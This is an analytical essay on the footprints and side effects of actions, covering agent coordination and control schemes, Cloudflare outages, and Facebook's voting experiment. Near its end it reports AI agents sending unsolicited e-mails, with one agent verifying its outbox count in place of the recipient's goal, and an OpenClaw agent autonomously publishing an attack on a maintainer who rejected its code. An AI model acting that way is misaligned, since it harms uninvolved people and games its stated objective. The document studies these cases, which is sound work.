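A write to a live cluster takes effect immediately. Nobody can copy the cluster, let an agent work on the copy and merge the result later. If two writes arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent has to undo one and apply both again. Each tool that writes therefore has three parts. The first saves what an undo will need, the second makes the change, and the third can restore the earlier state. A tool that deletes a database, for instance, first saves a copy of its structure and contents.

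The undo restores only the state of the objects that the builder declared. It can return a deployment to its previous image, but it cannot take back the answers that the wrong version has already given to customers. Lyu and colleagues note that the software alone cannot reverse the side effects of a program that has already run.

External mail and payments cannot be undone. The builder marks the tools that send them as unrecoverable, and the software blocks calls to these tools until every agent earlier in the order has finished. It then notifies the waiting agent that it may proceed. The delay prevents an agent from acting on information that an earlier agent is about to change, such as sending an invoice based on a price that is about to be corrected. It does not limit what recipients do after reading a message.

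### What coordination cost in the tests

Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of tasks, five based on AIOpsLab and five on WorkBench, a simulated office. Neither collection contains tasks that compete for the same objects, so the team wrote the second task of each pair by hand to create a conflict. They ran each pair ten times under each scheme, using the inexpensive model DeepSeek v4 flash. The table also shows one run of the canary incident under each scheme.

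| Coordination | Time for the canary incident | Canary's final image | Average speed over the ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | good | 1× |
| None | 31.8 s | bad | about 1.5× |
| Locks held until an agent finishes | 53.1 s | good | 1.04× |
| Restart after a conflict | 63.7 s | good | 0.93× |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | good | 1.4× |

Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended in a state that the agents could have produced by working one at a time in some order. CoAgent's rate was about 5% below that of serial work, because in five of the 100 runs an agent received a notice and wrongly dismissed it. CoAgent used 1.15 times as many tokens (the units of text that determine a language model's cost) as serial work, while restarting used 1.83 times as many.

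The two older methods did badly because the agents had large footprints. An agent typically begins by reading widely and takes minutes to finish, while a database transaction takes milliseconds. With locks, the agents blocked each other so often that they averaged 0.81 deadlocks per run. In the canary incident with restarts, B began by inspecting the whole namespace (a named section of the cluster). Each of A's three repairs therefore conflicted with something B had read, although only geo's image mattered to B's task, and B had to discard about 32 seconds of work. These tests show what happens when two agents conflict, but not how often agents conflict in ordinary use or how well the method works for larger teams.

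A second experiment tested whether the ToolSmith could supply enough tools. The ToolSmith started with no tools and worked through 71 AIOpsLab tasks, using the stronger DeepSeek v4 pro as the model. It ended with 25 tools, half of them built in the first 13 tasks. Twelve of the tools made changes, and the ToolSmith found a working undo for each. Agents with these tools completed 63 tasks, while an agent using bash completed 45. The agents with the tools took 80% as much time and cost 86% as much.

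This result suggests that declaring footprints is practical, but it does not show that the declared footprints are accurate. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the list of tools, which served as a checklist. For example, seeing a tool that lists the ports of each service can lead an agent to compare them, which would help even if the tool's footprint were wrong.

### Agents that own a slice of the state

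CoAgent lets agents read widely and tracks what they have read. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, each agent instead sees only the part of the state that its role covers. A human expert describes the field of work, and a language model derives the roles from this description. The model lists what each process has to read or write, which is the process's footprint. It then groups processes whose footprints largely overlap and gives each group a role with the combined footprint.

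The agents cannot change even their own slices directly. They send proposals to a program called the meta-agent, which has access to the whole state and accepts a change only if every listed invariant remains true. Slices alone are not enough. For example, two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one plans to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. The budget covers either purchase, but if neither agent knows about the other, together they overspend by $5,000.

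Applying separation logic would mean dividing the budget, say into $45,000 and $55,000. Each agent could then spend its share without consulting anyone, but the second agent could not make its purchase even if the first spent nothing. The meta-agent avoids this waste by checking each proposal against the whole budget, although every change then has to go through it.

One of the system's applications checks whether an Arizona health programme will pay for a drug test, and the relevant facts are spread over several slices. A patient who has gone more than 90 days without a positive result may have three detailed tests in 90 days. After a positive result, the limit becomes one in seven days. Suppose a patient under the first limit has a detailed test on 23 March, and a quick screening detects opioids on 26 March. The programme will not cover a second detailed test that day. The billing agent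 sees only past claims, while the clinical agent tracks the patient's category, which determines the limit. A billing agent working from the old category would conclude that the programme will pay.

The paper proves that agents can see and affect only their slices, and that every state the system reaches satisfies the invariants, even if the agents' proposals are malicious. This establishes locality only for the recorded state. The proof assumes that the surrounding software records outside events faithfully, and it leaves other software to confine the agents' tools in a sandbox. An agent may use tools while preparing a proposal, and a tool that sends a message then can affect the world without changing any slice.

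In the canary incident, the outcome would have depended on the list of invariants. If the list had included the rule that geo-canary and geo have the same image, B could still have created the canary from the bad image, since the two images matched then. The meta-agent would then have rejected A's repair of geo, because the repair would have made the images differ. A proposal that repaired both at once would have passed, but the canary might have been outside A's slice. If nobody had thought to write the rule, the meta-agent would have accepted every step of the original run.

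### Certificates for single actions

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* sketches a separation logic as a planned extension. The working version uses Hoare-style conditions on a model of the whole state. The agent proposes an action, and a small program checks the precondition, carries out the action and checks the postcondition. For example, before an agent deletes a draft, the file must exist, be more than 30 days old, belong to the user and be in the permitted folder. Afterwards, the new state must equal the old one without that file.

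This postcondition includes the frame claim that every other file in the model is unchanged. As in planning languages, the claim is true by definition. If a synchronisation program responds by deleting the same file from a colleague's computer, the certificate remains valid as long as the model contains only the first computer. The paper acknowledges that it assumes the conditions capture real safety. The machine-checked proof applies to the model, and the locality of real actions is assumed.

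The certificate for a series of actions requires each action to start in exactly the state in which the previous one ended. If another agent changes anything in the modelled state between two actions, even an unrelated file, the certificate fails. A frame rule would be useful here because the unrelated file could go into the frame.

In a small test on a file system, the checker blocked 12 of 18 actions that the experimenters had labelled unsafe. A list of forbidden patterns blocked five, and an agent without checks blocked none. The checker allowed all six harmless actions that moved, deleted or otherwise altered files. Of the six unsafe actions it allowed, five were deletions within a permitted limit of five, and it blocked the sixth deletion in that series. The other moved a recently modified file, and the rule for moving files did not consider how recently they had been modified. The checker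 had applied its rules correctly, so preventing that move would require a better rule.

### Contracts that cover every possible effect

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires more of a tool's description. An agent works under a contract, which might let it spend at most 2,000 euros on a trip and send a passport only to a consulate. With every tool call, the agent must supply a formal proof that the call complies with the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

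The proof relies on a model of the tool. Let E(s, s′) mean that a call starting in state s can actually pass through s′ at some point during its run, and let D(s, s′) mean that the tool's model allows this. For every call that the model permits, Ciliberto and colleagues assume that

if E(s, s′), then D(s, s′).

The agent then has to prove that every s′ with D(s, s′) satisfies the contract. The model must include every state that can occur, or the guarantee is invalid. It remains sound if it also includes states that never occur, although these make proofs harder to find. The agent must also prove that the model permits the call, since a call with no modelled results would satisfy the contract trivially. This requirement resembles the rule that a triple is false if its command can fault.

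The model has to cover the whole call, including whatever other people and programs may do during it, whereas a Hoare triple describes only the end state. For kubectl apply, the model has to include every relevant change the reconciliation loop can make while the command runs. The Airlock runs a control routine between calls, and a model of that routine has to cover the changes that continue after the command returns.

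The agent runs in a sandbox without credentials or a network connection of its own, except possibly to the provider of its language model. Direct access to the cluster would also be acceptable, but every tool's model would then have to include whatever any agent might do through that access.

Two further assumptions connect the recorded state to the world. The record must remain a true description of the world, and any world that fits a permitted record must be safe. Ciliberto and colleagues show how to establish the first assumption for payments. The tool enters each payment instruction in a protected register before sending it. It never removes the entry, even if the request times out, because the provider may still charge the account. If nobody can issue payments by another route, the register contains every instruction that could lead to a charge. If the provider also respects the limit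 on each instruction, the agent has spent no more than the total in the register.

Ciliberto and colleagues also explain how to combine tools for separate services, such as payments and hotel bookings. Giving each service its own part of the state is not enough, because a merchant may charge an earlier payment while a booking is under way. The booking may change the payment account, but only in ways the account could have changed while the payment tools were idle. This condition resembles the one for the cart and the red arm. For services that share a resource, they suggest separation logic as a possible extension.

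In this framework, the sandbox enforces limits on the agent's access. The framework assumes in general that the models cover every effect of the tools, though this can be proved for particular tools under stated conditions. The conclusion is a theorem about the recorded state, and it extends to the real world if the two further assumptions are true. The parties can list each remaining assumption and agree on who is responsible for it. A machine-checked version of the theory exists, but no one has yet tested whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough to do useful work.

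The paper covers one agent under one contract, so a contract for B would have to treat A's repair as an outside change. Suppose the contract said that geo-canary, once it exists, has the same image as geo. The model of B's call would have to allow geo's image to change during the call, so B could not prove that the two images stay the same. The Airlock would therefore never let B create the canary. One remedy is to prevent anyone else from changing geo while the contract lasts, but that would block A's repair. The other is to require only that the canary has the image that geo had when B read it. B could prove that, but the canary with the bad image also meets this requirement.

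## The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, engineers at the network company Cloudflare made a change to one database that caused websites around the world to show visitors error pages. Cloudflare's servers, in data centres in hundreds of cities, stand between websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and passing on requests. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) gives the company's own account of how the change led to the outage, which did not involve an attack.

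### From a permission to a worldwide failure

The database software, ClickHouse, spreads each table over many machines. Users query a table in a database called default, and ClickHouse collects the data from underlying tables in a second database, r0. Users already had implicit access to r0. At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare's engineers deployed a change that made this access explicit, so that queries could run under each user's own account instead of a shared one. The change was meant to improve isolation by letting the system apply limits to each user and stop one user's bad query from affecting the others.

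With explicit access, users also saw the r0 tables whenever they listed the database's columns. This affected Bot Management, a service that scores every request by how likely it is to come from an automated program. A machine-learning model calculates the scores from traits, called features, which it reads from a file. Every five minutes, a query built a new version of this file by listing the columns of a table named http_requests_features. The query did not specify a database, so after the change it covered the table in r0 as well as the one in default and returned duplicate rows.

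The model normally used about 60 features. The software that read the file reserved memory for them in advance and accepted at most 200. According to Prince, the query's output more than doubled and the bad file had more than 200 features. Doubling 60 gives only 120, and the post-mortem doesn't explain the difference. The file went to every machine in the network. Cloudflare's proxy is the program that handles each request. On machines running its newer version, the size check returned an error that the code didn't handle, so the proxy crashed and visitors received an error page.

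According to Prince's timeline, the first errors in customer traffic appeared at 11:28. For a while the network kept failing and recovering because engineers were updating the database gradually. The query produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part of the database, and a good file that repaired the network when it ran elsewhere. The team suspected an attack because of this pattern and because Cloudflare's status page, which doesn't run on Cloudflare's equipment, had gone down by coincidence.

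Other services that relied on the proxy also failed, including Workers KV, a data store that Cloudflare's login service for companies needs, and Turnstile, which checks that a visitor is human. Cloudflare's dashboard uses Turnstile on its login page, so most customers could not log in to change their settings. At 13:05 the engineers let Workers KV and the login service bypass the failing proxy. At 14:24 they stopped the production of new feature files, and by 14:30 an older file was in place and most traffic was flowing again. The last services recovered at 17:06.

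### Where the effect left the footprint

An engineer asked for the footprint of the permission change would probably have named the record of which users may see which tables. With the feature file as the frame, the frame rule gives

{r0 hidden * file has 60 features} grant {r0 visible * file has 60 features}.

This triple is true because the file was unchanged when the permission change finished on a machine. The effect went beyond the footprint only when the query next ran, read the list of columns, and wrote a larger file.

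There are three ways to describe what went wrong. The permission change may not have been local, it may have been local but changed state that another program depended on, or its footprint may have been written at the wrong level of detail.

The evidence mainly supports dependence. While the network was alternating between failure and recovery, part of the database had the new permissions even when the network was working. The permissions alone therefore did no damage, and each failure also required a run of the query. The repair also supports dependence, since Cloudflare stopped producing the file and restored an old version, and Prince mentions no reversal of the permission change.

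One can still call the permission change non-local by treating it as lasting until the query has run and the network has loaded the result. Thielscher, however, informally advised ending a step when someone could intervene. The engineers had 23 minutes between the deployment and the first errors, so by that advice the crash belongs to a later step.

The level of detail did matter, though, because a footprint that mentions only access rights gives nobody a reason to look for programs that list columns. The engineers could have written a better one, "the list of columns each user sees", since they intended to make those columns visible. But somebody would still have had to search for the programs that read that list, because the footprint doesn't name them.

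A specification of the query would have revealed the problem, because its precondition would have required each feature column to appear once in the list. The permission change alters that list, so a prover could not have put the precondition in the frame, and any proof that the query still worked after the change would have failed there. Prince reports that the people who wrote the query assumed the list would contain only columns from default, but the query did not enforce this.

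The query also had a larger footprint than its builders assumed. Adding the r0 columns to the visible list changed its result, just as adding cell 40 to a heap changes the result of a test for whether that cell is allocated. A condition restricting the query to the default database would have put the r0 columns in the frame.

### Programs that relied on an order nobody had promised

On 8 January 2026, a Cloudflare update exposed a similar dependence in programs the company didn't own. Cloudflare runs a public service, 1.1.1.1, that finds the numerical address for a website's name. If the name is an alias for another name, the answer contains an alias record as well as an address record. Neuteboom's *What came first* explains that a change meant to save memory put some alias records after the address instead of before it.

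Most programs were unaffected, but a widely used Linux function reads the records in order. It skipped the address because it had not yet read the alias that made the address relevant, and it reached the end of the answer without finding an address. Three models of Cisco network switch restarted repeatedly. The 1987 standard describes aliases as possibly prefacing the answer, and Neuteboom reads it as not requiring any order.

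The same thing can happen with memory allocation. If the specification allows any unused address, a program that relies on getting the lowest one works only until somebody replaces the allocator. Cloudflare restored the old order and proposed making it part of the standard, which would guarantee the behavior that programs had already been relying on.

### A file that was safe until it grew

The crash itself was a failure of safety monotonicity. Treat each row of the feature file as a cell, with its line number as the address. Let σ be a file of 60 rows, τ the extra rows that bring the total above 200, and R the relation that pairs each starting state of the new proxy with its possible outcomes. Then

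(σ, fault) ∉ R, but (σ • τ, fault) ∈ R.

The proxy ran safely on the small file but failed on the larger one, like the command that faults when more than three cells are active.

Some customers still used the old version of the proxy, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers whose rules blocked bots therefore turned away real visitors. Those whose rules did not use the scores noticed nothing. The extra rows changed the result without causing a fault, which violates the frame property.

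One could instead treat the whole file as a single cell. The additional rows then change the cell's value instead of enlarging the state, so safety monotonicity doesn't fail. The proxy's precondition is that the file contains at most 200 features, which the query didn't guarantee. Treating the file as one cell makes it easier to write a correct specification, because the limit applies to the whole file and a statement about 60 of its rows can't rule out more rows elsewhere.

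Extra load on a server can have the same effect as the extra rows. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's e-mail service failed because a hidden defect made its gateway servers unresponsive under increased load, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026). Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from another service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. The combination was within normal operating limits, but it caused servers that had run safely with fewer requests to fail.

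### Checks on what a program reads

After the outage, Cloudflare promised to check configuration files from its own systems as strictly as data from users. It later included this in a larger programme, described in its *Code Orange* (2025). On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that the work was complete.

If a program cannot read a new configuration file, it should now keep using the last one that worked. Under this rule, the proxy would have rejected the oversized file in November and continued to score requests with the old one. The extra rows would not have crashed the proxy or changed the scores, so this remedy restores both locality conditions. However, the scores then rely on older information.

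If no old file is available, the proxy lets traffic through with reduced protection. A specification can cover this by allowing two results, as malloc's does. Customers can then rely on their sites staying reachable, but not on the bot scores.

A check on size alone would miss other faults, such as blank fields. In June 2025, Google distributed a policy with blank fields to its data centres worldwide within seconds, and the program that read it crashed everywhere (Willison 2025, quoting Google's incident report). Keeping the last working file also helps with blank fields if the program detects that the new file is faulty, but it does not help with a well-formed file whose contents are wrong.

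Cloudflare has also written a rule requiring every service to check that the systems it depends on are in an expected state. AI reviewers look for violations in all of the company's code. Such a check on the feature query could have caught the duplicate columns before they reached a file. But somebody has to define the expected state, so the rule covers only the assumptions that engineers remember to write down.

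### Staged release and separate copies

In both November and December 2025, a configuration change reached Cloudflare's whole network at once. The company's distribution system delivers a new setting to 90% of servers within seconds. Engineers now use a new tool called Snapstone to release a change in stages and monitor its effects. Snapstone automatically reverses the change if something goes wrong. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November change would affect at most a small percentage of traffic.

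Releasing a change in stages limits how many machines fail, but it does not make the change local, since machines that receive a bad file may still fail. The right step also has to be staged. In November the permission change was gradual, but a single run of the query on an updated part of the database could produce a bad file for the entire network. The gradual permission change therefore made the failure intermittent and harder to diagnose, without containing the damage as a staged release of the file would have done.

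The monitoring also has to detect the harm. The January update to 1.1.1.1 began to spread at 23:48 on 7 January and had reached 90% of servers by 17:40 the next day, 39 minutes before Cloudflare declared an incident. The problem probably wasn't detected sooner because the failures occurred in other people's devices while Cloudflare's servers were still sending answers. Slower release also has a drawback, since Prince stresses that the feature file has to go out often and fast because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

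Cloudflare has also begun running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. This is the remedy closest to the separating conjunction, because a change to one copy leaves the others in the frame. The service that runs customers' own programs now has several copies, and updates go first to the copy for customers who don't pay. In one week of April 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 such releases. Anything the copies share, such as a common configuration file, could still make them fail together.

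### A switch that removed too much

Prince's list of remedies included more switches to turn off a faulty component everywhere at once. On 5 December 2025, before the staged release of settings was ready, one of Cloudflare's existing switches caused a second outage. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of the web traffic the company serves.

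Engineers had used the switch to turn off some internal test rules. It skipped the rules correctly, but the old proxy returned errors when later code tried to read the results those rules would have produced. The new proxy, which had crashed in November, did not have this problem because it is written in Rust, a language whose type system prevents this kind of mistake.

The proxy failed in November because something had been added to its state, and in December because something was missing. A local action may fault when a resource in its footprint disappears, so the December failure does not violate safety monotonicity. The switch removed the results of the test rules, which were in the footprint of the later code. Turning off a component therefore isolates it only if every program that uses its results can also run without them.

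### An action that exceeded its own footprint

On 20 February 2026, a change from the remedy programme caused a third outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a cleanup task that was meant to delete blocks of internet addresses that customers had brought to Cloudflare, but only those awaiting removal. The task requested the list with an empty value where the server expected some text, so the server returned every block and the task began deleting them all.

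The action itself was at fault, and the failure did not require a second program that depended on it. Its intended footprint was the blocks awaiting removal, but it deleted blocks outside that footprint. An engineer stopped the task 50 minutes later, after about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, or 25%, had gone offline. The task worked through the blocks gradually, which limited the damage. Restoring everything took until 23:03, just over five hours after the outage began, partly because the task had also deleted some customers' settings.

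Cloudflare plans an automatic cut-off that stops changes when they happen too fast or affect too much. It will limit how many blocks a faulty task can delete, but not which ones, so a task that deletes a few wrong blocks could still pass.

There is little evidence yet of how the completed programme performs. On 26 November 2026, Cloudflare's dashboard and the interfaces that customers' software uses to change settings failed for over two hours. Cached files and the security features on Cloudflare's servers continued to work, according to the status messages collected in APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare outage on Nov 26, 2026* (2026). Better separation should have this effect, but the messages don't include a cause, so the failure may never have threatened the rest of the network.

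### AI tools and the same missing information

So far, AI tools have contributed to outages mainly through changes that people approved or carried out. In November 2026, hurried fixes for security flaws that AI had found were linked to failures at several American banks and the National Security Agency. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, quotes a software executive who explains that the person approving a fix sees the recommendation but not the systems it touches. The engineers at Cloudflare could not see the affected systems either. Amazon attributed one incident on its shopping site to an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal page (Fortune, 2026). Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to play a more direct part. He predicts an outage in which agents with permission to make repairs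 try several, each making the problem worse, before any person gets involved.

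## A voting message sent to 61 million Facebook users

Cloudflare's new proxy reacted to the oversized file the same way on every machine, but people who receive a message decide for themselves how to respond and may influence others. The message's effects are therefore harder to trace than a crash. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, researchers from Facebook and the University of California, San Diego, showed 61 million Facebook users a reminder to vote. To measure its effects, they later checked public records to see whether users and their friends had voted.

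### The effect on recipients and their friends

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment that included everyone in the United States aged 18 or over who opened Facebook that day. The researchers randomly divided these users into three groups. About 60 million saw a "social message" at the top of the page that encouraged them to vote, linked to information about polling places, and had an "I Voted" button. It also showed how many users had clicked the button and the faces of up to six friends who had clicked it. Another 611,044 users saw the message without the faces, and a control group of 613,096 saw no message.

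People may click the button without voting, so the researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the social message than in the control group, with a standard error of 0.17. The message without faces had no measurable effect on turnout.

To measure the effect on friends, Bond and colleagues compared the friends of users who received the social message with the friends of users in the control group. Friends tend to resemble each other, and *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* explains that observational studies cannot separate this resemblance from influence. Bond and colleagues assigned the message at random, so resemblance could not explain a difference between the two groups of friends.

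The average user had 149 friends, but only "close friends", the fifth of friendships with the most interaction on the site, had a detectable influence on whether the user voted. For each close friend who received the message, a user's probability of voting rose by 0.224 percentage points. When the researchers randomly reshuffled who received the message on the same network, 95% of the results fell between −0.181 and 0.174, so chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large.

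Users had about ten close friends on average, so these small effects add up. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message caused about 60,000 recipients to vote, and another 280,000 people through its effect on their close friends. The total of 340,000 is 0.14% of the voting-age population. They note that George Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000, and that Al Gore would have won the presidency with that state.

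The figure of 60,000 counts only people the researchers could have matched to a voting record. They had records from 13 states with about 40% of the country's registered voters, so 6.3 million matches imply about 15.8 million nationwide, and 0.39% of that is about 61,000. The calculation assumes no effect on anyone else, which is why the figure is well below 234,000, or 0.39% of 60 million.

### The repeat in 2012

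Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, report a second experiment, on the day of the 2012 presidential election. This time they separated the banner at the top of the page from the stories about friends' voting further down. Most users could see both, and 1% were assigned to see neither.

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Users matched to voting records | 6.3 million | 15.1 million |
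| Effect on a recipient's turnout | 0.39 points | 0.24 points |
| Effect for each close friend who received the message | 0.224 points | 0.10 points |
| Close friends per user, as defined | about 10 | about 5 |
| Extra votes by recipients | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Extra votes through close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |

The repeat supports the finding that most of the effect falls on people other than the recipient, but its evidence for the direct effect is weak. The unadjusted difference in turnout was 0.17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. It rose to 0.24 and became statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010. A phone notification had also drawn some people to the site, which made a comparison of logged-in users unreliable, so the researchers had to include users who never logged in that day. Including them probably lowered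 the estimate.

The definition of a close friend is another weakness. Bond and colleagues say they chose the top fifth of friendships arbitrarily, and Jones and colleagues used the top tenth. Some of the same researchers worked on both experiments, so the second is not a fully independent replication. The users also did not know they were in an experiment (National Geographic, *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*).

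Another difficulty is that 98% of users in 2010 received the social message. For a user with ten close friends, the probability that none received it was 0.02¹⁰, or about one in 10¹⁷. The experiment therefore compared users whose close friends had nearly all received the message with users who had one fewer recipient among their close friends. The researchers reached 280,000 by multiplying the difference between these groups by the number of close friends, which assumes that the first friend to receive the message has as much influence as the tenth.

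### Assuming that people do not affect each other

In an ordinary drug trial, statisticians assume that one patient's pill does not affect another patient's health. Let d be the list of who receives the treatment, dᵢ the entry for person i, and Yᵢ(d) that person's outcome. The assumption is that

if dᵢ = d′ᵢ, then Yᵢ(d) = Yᵢ(d′).

The stable unit treatment value assumption is that person i's outcome stays the same when we change everyone else's treatment. Aronow and Samii (2013) use this standard name in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*. The assumption is the statistical counterpart of the frame property, where the action is treating one person and the frame is everybody else's outcomes.

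The voting message violated this assumption. Users in the control group saw no message, but nearly all their friends did, and some control users probably voted because their friends had seen it. The 0.39-point difference between the groups leaves out this influence because both groups were exposed to it. An analyst who relied on the assumption would have missed more than four fifths of the extra votes in the 2010 estimate.

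Simply dropping the assumption leaves too many possibilities. With n people there are 2ⁿ ways to assign a treatment, each of which might give a different outcome for every person, and the experimenter sees only one of them. Aronow and Samii therefore replace it with an exposure mapping, a function f that reduces the whole assignment to the features that matter for person i. They require that

if f(d, θᵢ) = f(d′, θᵢ), then Yᵢ(d) = Yᵢ(d′),

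where θᵢ describes the person's position in the network. For the voting message, f might give two facts, whether the user received it and how many close friends did. A user with five close friends then has 12 possible exposures, however large the network is.

Suppose five people, A to E, stand in a line, and each is friends only with those next to them. We toss a coin for each person to decide who gets a message. We want the average outcome for people who get no message but have at least one friend who does. A has one friend, so the probability of this exposure is ½ × ½ = ¼. B has two friends, so it is ½ × ¾ = ⅜. To keep people with many friends from dominating the average, we divide each observed outcome by its probability:

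estimate = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ/πᵢ.

The sum is over the people who had the exposure, and πᵢ is person i's probability of having it. Among those with the exposure, A's outcome would count four times and B's 2⅔ times. The average of the estimate over all possible coin tosses is exactly right.

This works only if the experimenter knows the probabilities, none of them is zero, and the mapping is correct. An analyst has to choose the mapping by judgment, which makes it similar to a declared footprint. *A systematic investigation of classical causal inference strategies under mis-specification* (2018) defines a person's interference neighbourhood as everyone whose treatment may affect that person. This reverses the direction of a footprint, starting from the person affected rather than the action. If the neighbourhood is the whole population, causal inference is impossible without further assumptions, much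 as framing is useless when the footprint is the whole state.

### Effects that fade with distance

Most exposure mappings include only people within a fixed number of steps of each person. Leung (2019), in *Causal Inference Under Approximate Neighborhood Interference*, objects that effects can spread further in common models of social influence. If I respond to what my friends do, and they respond to what their friends do, a message to a distant stranger can affect me slightly.

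Leung requires only that such influence fade. Take a random assignment D, keep it fixed for everyone within s steps of person i, and draw it again for everyone else to get D⁽ⁱ,ˢ⁾. The remaining influence from beyond distance s is

θₛ = maxᵢ E|Yᵢ(D) − Yᵢ(D⁽ⁱ,ˢ⁾)|,

the largest average change that this causes in anyone's outcome. The condition is that θₛ approaches zero as s grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on the size of the network.

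One model that satisfies it makes each person's outcome depend on the average outcome of their friends, multiplied by a number β between −1 and 1. The remaining influence is then at most a constant times |β|ˢ. Take the same line of five people, with β = ½, and let Y be the probability of voting. Suppose a message to A directly adds 8.4 points. A's change influences B, B's change influences both A and C, and so on. When everything has settled, the changes are:

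| Person | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in points | 9.7 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

We can check B, whose friends A and C changed by 9.7 and 0.7. Their average is 5.2, and half of that is 2.6.

The message affects everyone at least slightly, so its exact footprint is the entire line. If we ignore changes of less than 0.5 points, the footprint is A, B and C. This resembles the margin around a cutting tool, except that Lee's user has to supply that margin, whereas an experiment can measure this one. *Neighborhood Adaptive Estimators for Causal Inference under Network Interference* (2022) allows the margin, the distance at which interference stops, to differ from person to person.

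However, even if the effect on each person is within the margin, the total can be large. Suppose everyone has ten friends instead, in a very large network without loops. The same message then changes each friend by only 0.44 points and each friend of a friend by 0.02. With a margin of 0.5 points, the footprint contains only the recipient. But the changes to everyone else add up to 8.2 points, almost as much as the recipient's 8.6. Anyone who sets a margin therefore has to decide whether it limits the effect on each person or the total effect.

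### What an agent acting once does not have

An AI agent that sends a single message has no control group, so it can't observe what would have happened without the message. It usually doesn't know who the recipient's friends are or what they did afterwards. Leung notes that even a full experiment provides data on only one assignment on one network, so its results depend on assumptions about how far influence reaches. An agent acting once has even less information, because nobody chose the recipient at random with a known probability.

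A company that runs many agents could run such an experiment. It could hold back a random share of one kind of message, compare the results, and give every agent the measured margin. But the margin might not apply to other messages. In 2010, the message had no measurable effect on turnout when it was shown without the friends' faces. In 2012, the banner influenced recipients' close friends, but the stories further down the page had no detectable influence on the close friends of the people who received them.

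The margin would also be an average, whereas a footprint in separation logic identifies each resource. Bond and colleagues estimate that 280,000 people voted because of their friends, but they can't say which people.

### E-mails from AI Village

AI Village is a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, in which AI agents work on open-ended goals using a computer, a group chat and e-mail accounts. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the organisers asked ten agents on 22 December 2025 to do as many acts of kindness as they could for a variety of people. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited e-mails thanking programmers and teachers for their work.

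One e-mail went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the event from the project's logs. On Christmas Day, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in the data attached to a public code change, wrote six paragraphs of thanks and clicked Send. It then checked that Gmail had confirmed the message, that the e-mail was visible, and that the number of items in the Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59, before recording the act of kindness as complete.

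Pike responded with a furious public post. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied to the e-mail he received with the single word "Stop." The agent had carefully verified a postcondition about its outbox instead of the one the organisers had set about the recipient.

Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, thought the e-mails had wasted very little time but said people had reacted more negatively than the team expected. The team told the agents not to send unsolicited e-mail. Willison first thought disabling their accounts would be better, but then realised that an agent with a web browser could open another account elsewhere. The restriction therefore depended on the agents following the instruction.

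A message that is harmless by itself may also become a burden when there are many others. One thank-you note takes a minute to read, but hundreds could use up a working day. This resembles a failure of safety monotonicity, because the recipient's attention is limited and every sender uses some of it without knowing how much is left.

An e-mail also can't be unsent, and an apology or correction takes up more of the recipient's time. In May 2026, Willison discussed another experiment, in which an agent made mistakes and then sent suppliers several e-mails, marked as emergencies, to change or cancel orders. He argued that a human operator should approve any outbound action that affects other people.

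### An attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He explains in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) that AI tools had brought a surge of poor contributions. The project therefore required a human who understood the changes to be involved in any new code. The agent, called MJ Rathbun and running on the software OpenClaw, proposed a small improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request under this policy. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words on its own website, attacking his character and motives.

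Other people then extended the effect. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica published an article about the dispute containing quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. The site later withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised.

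The agent's operator came forward anonymously and, in a statement reproduced on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, denied having ordered the attack or read the post before publication. The operator had told the agent to write frequent blog posts, and usually answered its questions about comments on its code with "you respond, dont ask me". A file describing the agent's personality included an instruction not to back down if it was right. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote the post or prompted it in a chat. According to activity data on The Shamblog, the post appeared eight hours into a continuous 59-hour run, which he considers good evidence that the agent was working autonomously.

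The agent had its own accounts and ran in a sandbox that limited which files and accounts it could reach. This protected the operator's personal data, and there is no sign that the sandbox failed. But the agent was allowed to publish on its own website, and by doing so it harmed someone who had no connection with the operator.

### One agent for each user

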